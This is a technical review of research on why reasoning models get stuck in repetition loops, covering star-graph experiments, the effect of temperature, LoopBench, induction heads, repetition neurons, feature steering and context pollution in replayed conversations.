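Self-reinforcement makes a loop hard to leave, but something else must first bring the model back to the same text. One reasoning model, while listing sets of digits that add up to 17, wrote "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" over and over until it reached its output limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) argues that such loops begin with errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training data and those the model learned. The paper's experiments suggest that loops can start and continue without self-conditioning, and that self-conditioning can then make them harder to escape.

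### How often the models loop

Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. The rule is strict because mathematical text often contains legitimate repetition. When they required only ten appearances of a ten-token sequence, the share of QwQ-32B's answers counted as looping rose from 4 to 49 percent, but nearly all the extra cases they read were harmless, such as an expression that recurs in a derivation.

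The table gives the share of answers with a loop on AIME 2024 and 2025, with greedy decoding and a limit of 30,000 tokens.

| Model | Source of its reasoning examples | Answers with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
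| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones trained on the same data. The OpenThinker3 models looped more than QwQ-32B, the teacher whose reasoning they had learned from. The teacher rarely looped, so the students probably did not learn most of their loops by copying it. Size could account for much of the gap, since even the larger student has less than a quarter of the teacher's parameters. That would still fit Pipis and colleagues' explanation, because a smaller network may reproduce its teacher's probabilities less accurately.

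Most models also looped more on the five problems that were hardest for them than on the five that were easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easiest five. They often reached the answer, wrote that they would present it, and then repeated that statement. This happened more on problems they could solve.

Instruction-tuned models looped less than reasoning models from the same family. The ordinary Phi-4 barely looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looped more, but less than its reasoning counterpart, which looped 54 percent of the time. Instruction-tuned models write shorter answers and so have fewer chances to loop, although the researchers partly allowed for this by counting 10 repetitions as a loop for these models, instead of 20. They suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains many backward steps, such as restating the problem or starting again.

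Reinforcement learning made little difference to Phi-4, but the training was light. Liquid AI, which develops small models, greatly reduced looping by penalizing it directly. According to *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, 15.0 percent of the model's answers looped after it had learned from examples of reasoning. The rate fell to 4.3 percent after training on pairs of answers in which the looping one was marked as worse, and to 0.4 percent after reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition. Rewarding correct answers may therefore not be enough to remove loops, though the two models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

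Developers of much larger models also train them to avoid loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a training stage to counter loops in all six model sizes, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

### A hard step loses to an easy one

To find out how errors in learning lead to loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a task where every step has a known correct probability. The task uses a star graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node called the root. A separate start node connects only to the root, and the goal is at the end of one of the paths. The prompt lists all the connections and names the start and the goal, and the network has to write a walk from the start to the goal.

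The training walks imitate reasoning that sometimes starts over. At every node, the walk moves one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A network that learned these probabilities perfectly would never loop under greedy decoding, because the step forward is always more probable.

Returning to the start is easy to learn because the prompt names the start node. Moving forward is also easy at most nodes, but at the root the network has to identify which of the *n* paths ends at the goal before it writes the next node. If it can't, it splits the probability of moving forward evenly, so each path gets 0.7/*n*. With five paths, each gets 0.14, while returning to the start still has 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most probable step, so it returns to the start every time it reaches the root. The same happens with three or four paths, but if there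 are only two, each gets 0.35 and the walk continues.

This division is the best that such a network can do. Let *q*₀ be the probability it gives to returning and *q*ᵢ the probability it gives to path *i*. Averaged over examples in which each path is equally often the right one, the training loss at the root is

−0.3 × ln(*q*₀) − (0.7/*n*) × (ln(*q*₁) + … + ln(*q*ₙ))

which is smallest when *q*₀ = 0.3 and every *q*ᵢ = 0.7/*n*. More training of the same kind would not help unless the network learned to tell the paths apart.

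The calculation assumes that the network's only input is its current position, but a transformer, the type of network behind language models, also receives the whole walk so far. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with 85 million parameters. On graphs with five long paths, many of its greedy walks alternated between the start and the root, and only 5.5 percent reached the goal, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. On graphs with five short paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, it was almost always correct and did not loop.

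Shrinking the network made it loop again, even on short paths. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never returned from the root to the start, but a 2-layer network did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer network about 53 times. The smaller networks also assigned the return step a probability above its true value of 0.3. Limited capacity can therefore make a step hard to learn, which would explain why smaller reasoning models loop more.

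Real models show some evidence of the same mechanism. In one competition problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its reasoning where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that only 1 of them contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with 34 when QwQ-32B continued from the same text. OpenThinker3-1.5B thus gave too little probability to useful steps, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers analyzed only two problems this way, and steps in real reasoning are much harder to define than moves on a graph.

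### Small preferences that persist

A network can also loop when nothing in the task is hard to learn. In a second experiment, the training walks took one of the five paths at random each time they reached the root, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there, so the correct probability of each path was always 0.2.

The trained network came close to this, but its probabilities were slightly uneven. Random sampling picks a path with a probability of 0.21 only slightly more often than one with 0.19, but greedy decoding picks the path with 0.21 every time. If that path still has the highest probability when the walk returns to the root, the walk goes down the same dead end again.

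Under greedy decoding, the model visited its most visited path about 12 times per walk on average, and 44 percent of walks reached the goal. At the positive temperatures tested, it visited its most visited path about twice, and accuracy was about 99 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a divisibility problem. After reaching a contradiction, it went back, derived the same wrong condition and reached the same contradiction several more times.

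Self-conditioning, in which a network becomes more likely to repeat a choice because it sees that choice in its context, can't be the only reason the network keeps favoring the same path. Pipis and colleagues tested this by also tracking the path with the second-highest probability, which greedy decoding does not select. Between one visit to the root and the next, the top-ranked path stayed the same 80 percent of the time and the second-ranked path 60 percent. Both figures would be about 20 percent if the network ranked the paths afresh at each visit. The second-ranked path therefore tended to persist even though the network had not just chosen it.

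One weakness of the test is that a path ranked second at one visit may have been chosen at an earlier one, since the top-ranked path changed in about a fifth of cases. The 20-point difference between the two figures doesn't measure self-conditioning, because a leading option may be more stable simply by being further ahead.

The probabilities provide stronger evidence. The most visited path had a probability of about 0.21 at the first visit and stayed near that value no matter how often the network had already taken it. This preference was enough to produce a loop under greedy decoding.

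The researchers also trained the network to use its history to avoid repetition. In another set of training walks, they lowered by 0.1 the probability of each path already taken and shared the difference among the other paths. The resulting network never took the same path twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

In a third experiment, which combined the two causes, an earlier mistake did make its own repetition more likely. The graph had ten paths. The training walks took the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. A network that can't tell the paths apart gives each of them 0.1. Once it has followed a wrong path and come back, it can recognize that path from its history and give it the correct 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so greedy decoding picks the same dead end again. The history makes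 that one error more likely but barely changes the total probability of choosing a wrong path, which rises from 90.0 to 90.3 percent. The trained network behaved much as this calculation suggests. Its greedy walks visited one path about 17 times on average, and only 15 percent reached the goal.

### How self-conditioning strengthens a loop

In the first star-graph experiment, the probability of returning to the start also did not grow as the walk repeated itself. By contrast, in two loops from a real model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the most likely token rose toward 1 as the loop continued, as it does when researchers repeat a sentence in the context.

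Pipis and colleagues reproduced this rise by adding walks that only went back and forth between the start and the root, which made up one in a thousand training examples. These examples were too rare to noticeably change the network's behavior at the beginning of a walk. But once a walk had gone back and forth several times, the probability of returning again climbed toward 1.

Bayes' theorem shows why so few looping examples are enough. In an ordinary walk, the probability of going from the start to the root and back is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while in a looping example it is 1. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping example by about 4.8. An ideal predictor would put the probability of returning to the start at about 30 percent on the first visit to the root, 39 percent after three returns, 84 percent after five and 96 percent after six.

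This is the same kind of reasoning as in the example of careful and careless writers, but about looping text instead of careless text. Some pages in large training collections repeat themselves many times, so a language model could learn to make the same inference. The experiment shows that this inference could cause the rising probabilities in real models, but not that it actually does.

The added loops did the most harm where the network already tended to loop. In the version with one hard step, they raised the average number of returns from 6 to 34 at a temperature of 0.2. In the version with small preferences, the probability showed a similar rise only once loops made up 1 percent of the examples. The average probability of the most visited path then grew from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. But random sampling usually broke these loops before the probability built up, so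 the effect on accuracy was small.

The history also seemed to matter when QwQ-32B continued its student's work on the divisibility problem. When it started from the first contradiction, it corrected the mistake in all five attempts. When it started later, after the student had already repeated itself, it fell into the student's final loop in all five. The earlier repetition may have caused this, but the model was also working on a different step of the problem.

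The figures for the small networks come from a corrected version of the paper, published in October 2026. After Taehyun Kim pointed out a software error in the original training, the researchers retrained the affected networks. The correction changed the strength of some effects, including this one, but not the main conclusions.

### What temperature repairs

Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely, so a model is more likely to leave a loop. For the root with five indistinguishable paths, this effect follows from the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.14.

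| Temperature | Probability of returning to the start | Average returns before taking a path | Chance that the path is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | Never takes one | – |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.6 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature ends the loop but leaves the last column unchanged, because the network still hasn't learned which path to take. It can only reach the goal reliably by trying one path after another. When Pipis and colleagues added such exploration to the training walks, the network reached the goal in 72 percent of cases at a temperature of 1, while the process that generated the training walks almost always reached it. The network's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

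When the errors in learning were small, a temperature of 1 corrected nearly all of their effect. In the experiment with slightly uneven preferences, the network's walks at that temperature were about as long as the training walks. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when a model has not learned the necessary step, and a reasonable fix when its probabilities are only slightly off.

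Raising the temperature helps less once a loop has started. Chen and Wang sampled from all tokens, so no loop could lock, but 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured outputs still looped to the length limit at a temperature of 0.6, and 24 did at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature also makes locking easier when the program applies it before nucleus sampling. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, a temperature of 0.7 is enough to lock any token whose original probability is above about 0.82.

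Loops may also have made randomness look more helpful to reasoning than it is. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model scored higher as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After the company trained most of the loops away, the model scored best with almost greedy decoding and worse at a temperature of 1. Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern. For these two small models, a higher temperature seems to have helped mainly by preventing loops.

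### Circular reasoning on LoopBench

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) give self-reinforcement a larger role. They describe a loop as a trap in which the text a model has written is the reason it writes that text again. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause such loops. Three of its seven tasks require calculations to hundreds of decimal places, such as long division. The other four require long chains of logic, such as working out who is lying in a circle of 30 people.

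They counted numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, separately from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table gives results at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
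| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.6% | 24.8% |

Statement loops were far more common in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned ones, which agrees with the results of Pipis and colleagues. Numerical loops occurred in all types of model, but some may not be failures. One of the published problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a loop.

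Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size, but they based this mainly on both kinds of loop combined. In the table, statement loops became rarer with size in both model families, while numerical loops became more common in Qwen3. The two studies therefore largely agree about loops in reasoning.

Raising the temperature reduced looping here too, though not steadily in every model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92 percent of the problems at a temperature of 0.1, 62 percent at 0.6 and 19 percent at 1. For Phi-4-reasoning, the figures were 53, 41 and 48 percent. The researchers also sampled from more tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature alone may not explain the changes. Commercial models looped much less. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning looped on 4.7 percent of the problems, almost always by repeating digits.

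### Circular meaning before repeated text

A model's reasoning may start to repeat before its wording does. Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the average activity in the network's last layer and sorted the sentences into 200 groups. In the loops they present from two models, the reasoning began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Typical sentences were "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" and "This is getting too complicated".

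Words such as "Wait" and "But" appeared more often shortly before the text began to repeat, and the network gave them more attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that statement loops start when a model can't solve a problem but keeps generating attempts. This fits the idea that a model takes an easy step when it has not learned the hard one.

The researchers attribute the persistence of loops to a "V-shaped" attention pattern, in which the network attends mostly to the beginning of the context and the latest 128 tokens, and much less to the text in between. Once the latest tokens are all copies of the same text, most of what the network attends to makes another copy more likely. But the researchers measured attention without changing it, so the pattern could be a result of the loop as well as a cause.

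Preventing a model from repeating exact text does not necessarily stop it from going in circles. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), researchers edited models with 26 and 31 billion parameters to suppress loops. On difficult factual questions, the edited models mostly kept correcting themselves in new words, and one used thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode. The paper notes that suppressing repetition can't supply a missing fact. Counts of repeated text miss these cases, so they understate how often models get stuck.

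### Predicting a loop before it starts

If circular reasoning comes before repeated text, a program might be able to give a warning in time. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the network's activity during loops from its activity during normal reasoning. It gives each sentence a score *x*, and the program keeps a running total:

*S*(*i*) = max(0, *S*(*i* − 1) + *x*(*i*) − *r*)

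The constant *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. If *r* is 1 and the scores are 0, 3, 0, 3, 3 and 3, the total goes 0, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7. The total starts to fall after a single high score but keeps rising during a series of them. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight reasoning models, this method detected between 64 and 76 percent of statement loops before the text began to repeat. The average warning came 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition. This supports the claim that something changes in the network before the repetition appears.

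The method also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of answers without loops. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it caught 76 percent of loops and raised false alarms in 28 percent of answers without them. About half of the answers in the test looped, but far fewer do in ordinary use. If 5 percent looped, only one alarm in eight would be right. Detecting repetition that has already begun is easier. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues) reports that a single linear classifier can do it while the model is still writing.

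## Evidence from inside the network

Classifiers can detect a loop from a network's activity, but they do not show which parts of the network cause it. To find causes, researchers change the activity of one part and check whether the output changes. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network of several thousand neurons processes the result. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into scores for the possible next tokens after the last layer.

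The most common test is ablation, which means switching off part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero. If repetition then becomes rarer, that part contributed to it under the conditions of the test, though it may not be the only cause or the part that started the loop. If repetition doesn't change, another part may have compensated for the missing one.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a copying mechanism made of two attention heads in different layers. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises that token's score. If B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after the next A, whatever tokens A and B are.

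Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The current token is "cat", and the earlier "sat" is marked as following "cat", so the induction head raises the score of "sat". Once the model writes "sat", the same process favors "on", then "the", "mat" and the full stop. "The" followed the first full stop, so the head favors "The" again and, acting alone, would repeat the sentence indefinitely.

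The same operation is useful when the context contains solved examples. Olsson and colleagues show heads that match identical tokens and also similar ones, such as a word and its translation. In a prompt that labels garlic and kale as plants, such a head could find those labels when the next item is "beet". It would also produce the rise in probability that Yan and colleagues measured when they repeated "Answer is A".

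Ablations gave strong evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small networks without feed-forward layers, but for large models the evidence is only correlational. The heads form in a short window early in training, when most of the ability to use context also appears. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, reports that the timing depends on the batch size and context size used in training, not on the size of the model.

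### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched the feed-forward layers of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each model and scored every neuron by

average activity in the 30 tokens after repetition began − average activity in the 30 tokens before

Only a few neurons had high scores, most of them in the last layer and a second group in the middle layers. The activity of the highest-scoring neurons kept rising as the repetition continued, though this could be a result of the repetition as well as a cause.

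To test whether these neurons cause repetition, Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new texts and set the neurons to zero from the point where repetition began. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. They conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the repetition problem. That estimate comes from the most favorable settings, and the share is not fixed, because parts of a network can substitute for one another.

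They also raised the neurons' activity in texts without repetition. This made more texts repetitive than raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons did, but the random neurons also caused many repetitions. Disturbing a network can therefore make it repeat itself even if the disturbed part has nothing to do with copying. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying rather than particular words.

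### Switching off heads and neurons together

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested whether such interventions impair in-context learning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten examples in which strings with a pattern, such as XHXH, were labeled "Foo" and strings without one, such as ZEWF, were labeled "Bar". They then switched off 250 repetition neurons or the 31 strongest induction heads, which are 3 percent of all heads. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall, the share of patterned inputs that the model labeled correctly.

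| Pattern | Middle-layer neurons off | Late-layer neurons off | Induction heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair (XHXH) | −4 | −43 | −77 |
| Repeated letter (VDDD) | −2 | −56 | −77 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −7 | −68 | −75 |
| Fruit, then animal | −2 | −38 | −53 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −5 | −59 | −63 |

With the induction heads off, the model became more likely to answer that there was no pattern, so the drop in recall on patterned strings overstates how much worse it performed overall. In the first task, recall fell by 77 points, but accuracy on patternless strings rose by 14.5 points. Half of the strings had a pattern, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points.

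Switching off both the induction heads and the late-layer neurons lowered recall by more than 90 percent in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But in a strict chain, switching off either one would lower recall as much as switching off both. The larger combined loss suggests that each also contributes separately, or that neither ablation was complete.

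In 100 texts that originally contained loops, switching off the late-layer neurons reduced repetition by up to 40 percent. Switching off the top 3 percent of induction heads also reduced it sharply. However, switching off more heads increased repetition again, and switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat.

Switching off middle-layer neurons was a better compromise because it reduced repetition with little loss of in-context learning. In translation into English, it lowered BLEU scores by at most 0.8 points, compared with up to 12 for the late-layer neurons. However, the share of distinct word pairs in the translations fell slightly, so there is no sign that ordinary translations became less repetitive.

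### Whether induction heads take over in a loop

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger theory, that induction heads crowd out the rest of the network during a loop. They asked models to repeat a token up to 512 times and used activation patching, which copies a part's activity from one run into another to see how much of the first run's prediction returns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the induction heads' share of the total influence rose sharply during repetition and stayed fairly low in ordinary tasks.

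The authors withdrew the paper in December 2025, but the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the theory without mentioning the withdrawal. The evidence also had problems. Wang and colleagues had selected the heads for their effect on copying, so it is unsurprising that these heads had a large share of the influence in a copying task. They also reported that weakening the heads made the model accurately follow requests for up to 512 repetitions, but one of their tables shows about 119 repetitions for a request of 512.

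Long repetition can also make a model less likely to repeat a word again. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models asked to keep repeating a word can fail and write unrelated text instead. It traces the failure to a circuit that normally directs a large amount of attention to the first token. Long repetitions disrupt this circuit.

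### Loops without a copying circuit

Mahaut and Franzon's findings suggest that repetition has more than one source, so switching off induction heads might not end all of it. When the prompt contained only repeated text, the loops relied on a dedicated set of attention heads that became more specialized over training. Loops that followed a human-written opening appeared early in training and had no clearly defined circuit. In these loops, the model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context.

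That interpretation is less certain than the difference itself. An earlier version of the paper described copying as the default for a model with little context, and attributed the other loops to broad support from many heads. The separation was also weaker in the smallest, 70-million-parameter model, which relied on the same two heads in both cases.

The earlier version also reports that the two kinds of loop may become more alike as copies accumulate, so a loop could begin as a fallback and continue as copying. This would fit the account by Pipis and colleagues, in which a model first repeats an easy step because it has not learned the hard one.

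Repetition may also depend on parts of the network that suppress copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied prompts that mention one name twice and another name once, where the name mentioned once is the right answer. Early in training, Pythia models preferred the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the output of the attention heads that copied it with those heads' average output on other prompts, models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters shifted toward the right name. In the smallest model, the head that later suppresses the repeated name was still almost inactive. These models were only partly trained, so the experiment doesn't show that finished models loop for the same reason.

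### Turning features up and down

Some researchers intervene on features instead of heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as names or dates. Steering means adding a multiple of one feature to the layer's activity:

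new activity = old activity + λ × feature direction

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, strengthened individual features to find those that made the output repetitive. They then strengthened or weakened these repetition features as a group. The table gives repeat scores for questions that ask for a list. The scores are based on how often single words recur, so ordinary text, which also repeats words, does not score zero.

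| Model and layer | Unaltered | Other features up | Repetition features up | Repetition features down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The rise in the fourth column is close to guaranteed because the researchers selected the features for that effect. It shows that the features can cause repetition, but doesn't establish that they do so in ordinary use. The last column is better evidence because the researchers did not select the features for what happens when they are turned down. Turning the features down changed little on ordinary factual questions, where the answers were less repetitive to begin with.

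The features that appeared for more than one set of questions were about names, times and mathematics. Some of the increase may therefore come from text that keeps returning to one subject, rather than from a general mechanism for repetition.

### Copying wrong examples

The best-known internal evidence on errors predates reasoning models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of text classification with either correct or wrong labels. The wrong labels were consistent, so every positive review, for instance, might be labeled "negative". To see how an answer developed, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring step to the running total after an earlier layer.

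In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and wrong examples, but it then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset. To find which later parts were responsible, the researchers removed everything after layer 16, only the attention heads in those layers, or only the feed-forward networks in them. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets.

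| Parts removed | After wrong examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feed-forward networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late attention heads recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost, so these heads often turned a right answer midway through the network into a wrong one. This explains less than half of the gap. The effect was clearest in GPT-J. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point.

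Halawi and colleagues also found "false induction heads", which attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and promote those labels. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9 percent, while removing random heads barely helped. When only half of the examples were wrong, which is closer to an ordinary history of mistakes, the gap narrowed by about 15 percent. They note that setting a head's output to zero can itself disrupt the network, and suggest replacing it with the head's average output, as Dahiya and Blondin later did.

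*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes how a model can infer a rule from incorrect examples and apply it. Every sum in the paper's prompts is 1 too high. The model computes the ordinary sum and then adds 1, a step that certain attention heads infer from the examples. A history in which every update is 1 too high could mislead a model in the same way. This would produce new errors in a running sum, which label copying and self-reinforcement explain poorly. Errors of varying size would give the model no rule to infer.

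Other recent work is less directly about self-conditioning. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) traces errors in longer reasoning to competition between attention heads, but it doesn't explain how an earlier error affects the next step. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines how irrelevant context distracts models.

The experiments that switched off repetition neurons, induction heads or features used models with at most 13 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. Researchers have suppressed loops in models of up to 31 billion parameters, but Sinha and colleagues observed self-conditioning on errors in models of up to about a trillion. Activation patching could connect the two lines of research. An experimenter would run the same running-sum problem with a correct history and a wrong one, copy the activity of one part of the network at a time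 from the correct run into the wrong one, and check which parts restore accuracy at the next turn.

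## Evidence from real conversations and agent runs

Most of the experiments so far used mistakes that researchers had chosen. In ordinary use, the model makes its own mistakes, and users react to them. Records of this use show what goes wrong, and replaying a real conversation with part of its history changed can help explain why.

### Replaying real chats without the model's replies

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit from Their Own Words?*, replayed 350 conversations that people had held with GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The conversations came from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and had 5 to 10 rounds each. They kept the users' messages, had a model answer them again, and varied how much of the history they gave it. They tested Qwen3-4B, an R1-Distill model with 8 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. From the second round on, GPT-5 compared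 each answer with one written from the full history and picked the better one or declared a tie.

The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history.

| History the model saw | Comparable quality | Comparable focus on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
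| User messages without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" here includes significantly worse results, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were at most 10 percentage points apart. Even so, the models seldom seemed to need the full text of their older replies. One reason is that 36 percent of the later messages were new requests that didn't depend on the conversation. Another 31 percent gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow by starting again from the user's original request.

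The replies in the history came from the original chatbots, so this comparison does not measure self-conditioning. In another version of the experiment, each model saw its own earlier replies. The R1-Distill model and GPT-OSS-20B answered better when these were removed, although they had answered worse when the original chatbots' replies were removed. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still answered better with the full history.

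The reversal suggests that the R1-Distill model and GPT-OSS-20B did worse because they saw their own replies, but two other differences could also explain it. The original replies came from GPT-4 and other leading models, so they were probably better. The users had also been responding to those original replies, so their messages no longer fitted the conversation once the replies were replaced. For example, a user who wrote that the second suggestion wasn't working meant a suggestion by the original chatbot, which the tested model had never made. The results don't follow model size either, since Qwen3-4B was the smallest of the four. Its results are hard to interpret because the researchers limited it to 1,024 tokens per answer with reasoning turned on, and GPT-5's criticisms included answers that stopped in mid-sentence.

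### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented content or stylistic habits that carry over from a model's earlier replies into later ones. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3 percent), although the published counts by type add up to 103. The flagged replies came from 39 percent of the conversations.

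| Type | Replies | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | Continues an earlier story, assumption or task instead of following the latest message |
| Code carryover | 30 | Reuses faulty code, or the syntax of a programming language the user has dropped |
| False fact carried over | 27 | Treats its own earlier invention as true |
| Reasoning habits carried over | 6 | Repeats or amplifies a long-winded pattern of reasoning |
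| Formula carryover | 1 | Applies an earlier formula wrongly |

The paper's main example involves UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for plotting complex data in two dimensions. GPT-5.2 wrote a UMAP function that used the Jaccard distance, a measure suited to yes-or-no data. When the user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", its t-SNE function also used the Jaccard distance. Without its earlier replies in the conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote t-SNE code with the standard distance. GPT-5 rated the t-SNE code with the Jaccard distance 3 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the code with the standard distance 8.

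The t-SNE implementation in the programming library scikit-learn accepts the Jaccard distance, although the paper calls this setting a bug because it supposedly doesn't. The user's data had not changed either, so the setting may have been a reasonable choice. The example still clearly shows a setting carried over from one reply to the next.

GPT-5.2 made a clearer error while helping a user build a chart for an Android app. The import paths it gave, which tell a program where to find library code, did not exist. The user objected and supplied the correct function names. The model agreed and adopted the names, but kept the invented paths in that reply and the next. When it could not see its earlier replies, it wrote the correct paths.

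In this case, the model repeated an old error. Most cases of code carryover and false facts are also repeated errors, so they are closer to inherited errors than to self-conditioning. Intent override can happen even after a good reply. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on its explanation of nested functions in Python, it wrote another tutorial in the same style. The 14 percent figure therefore measures how often earlier replies cause any kind of problem, and self-conditioning in the strict sense would account for only part of it.

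The researchers tested whether a long context alone could explain the problem. For the 96 flagged replies of the three most common types, they replaced all of the model's earlier replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new answers. This rules out length as the full explanation, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the unrelated text contained no assumption or bug from the conversation for the model to carry over. Some flags would also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, since its output varies from run to run.

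At least once, GPT-5.2 identified the replacement text as faulty but treated it as its own. It apologized that its earlier replies were "unrelated garbage text", although it had not written them.

### How far to trust the AI judges

One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on focus. With a sample of that size, the true rate of agreement on quality could be anywhere from about 85 to 97 percent. GPT-5's verdicts are good enough to detect large differences between types of history, but one person's agreement is weak evidence that they can detect small ones.

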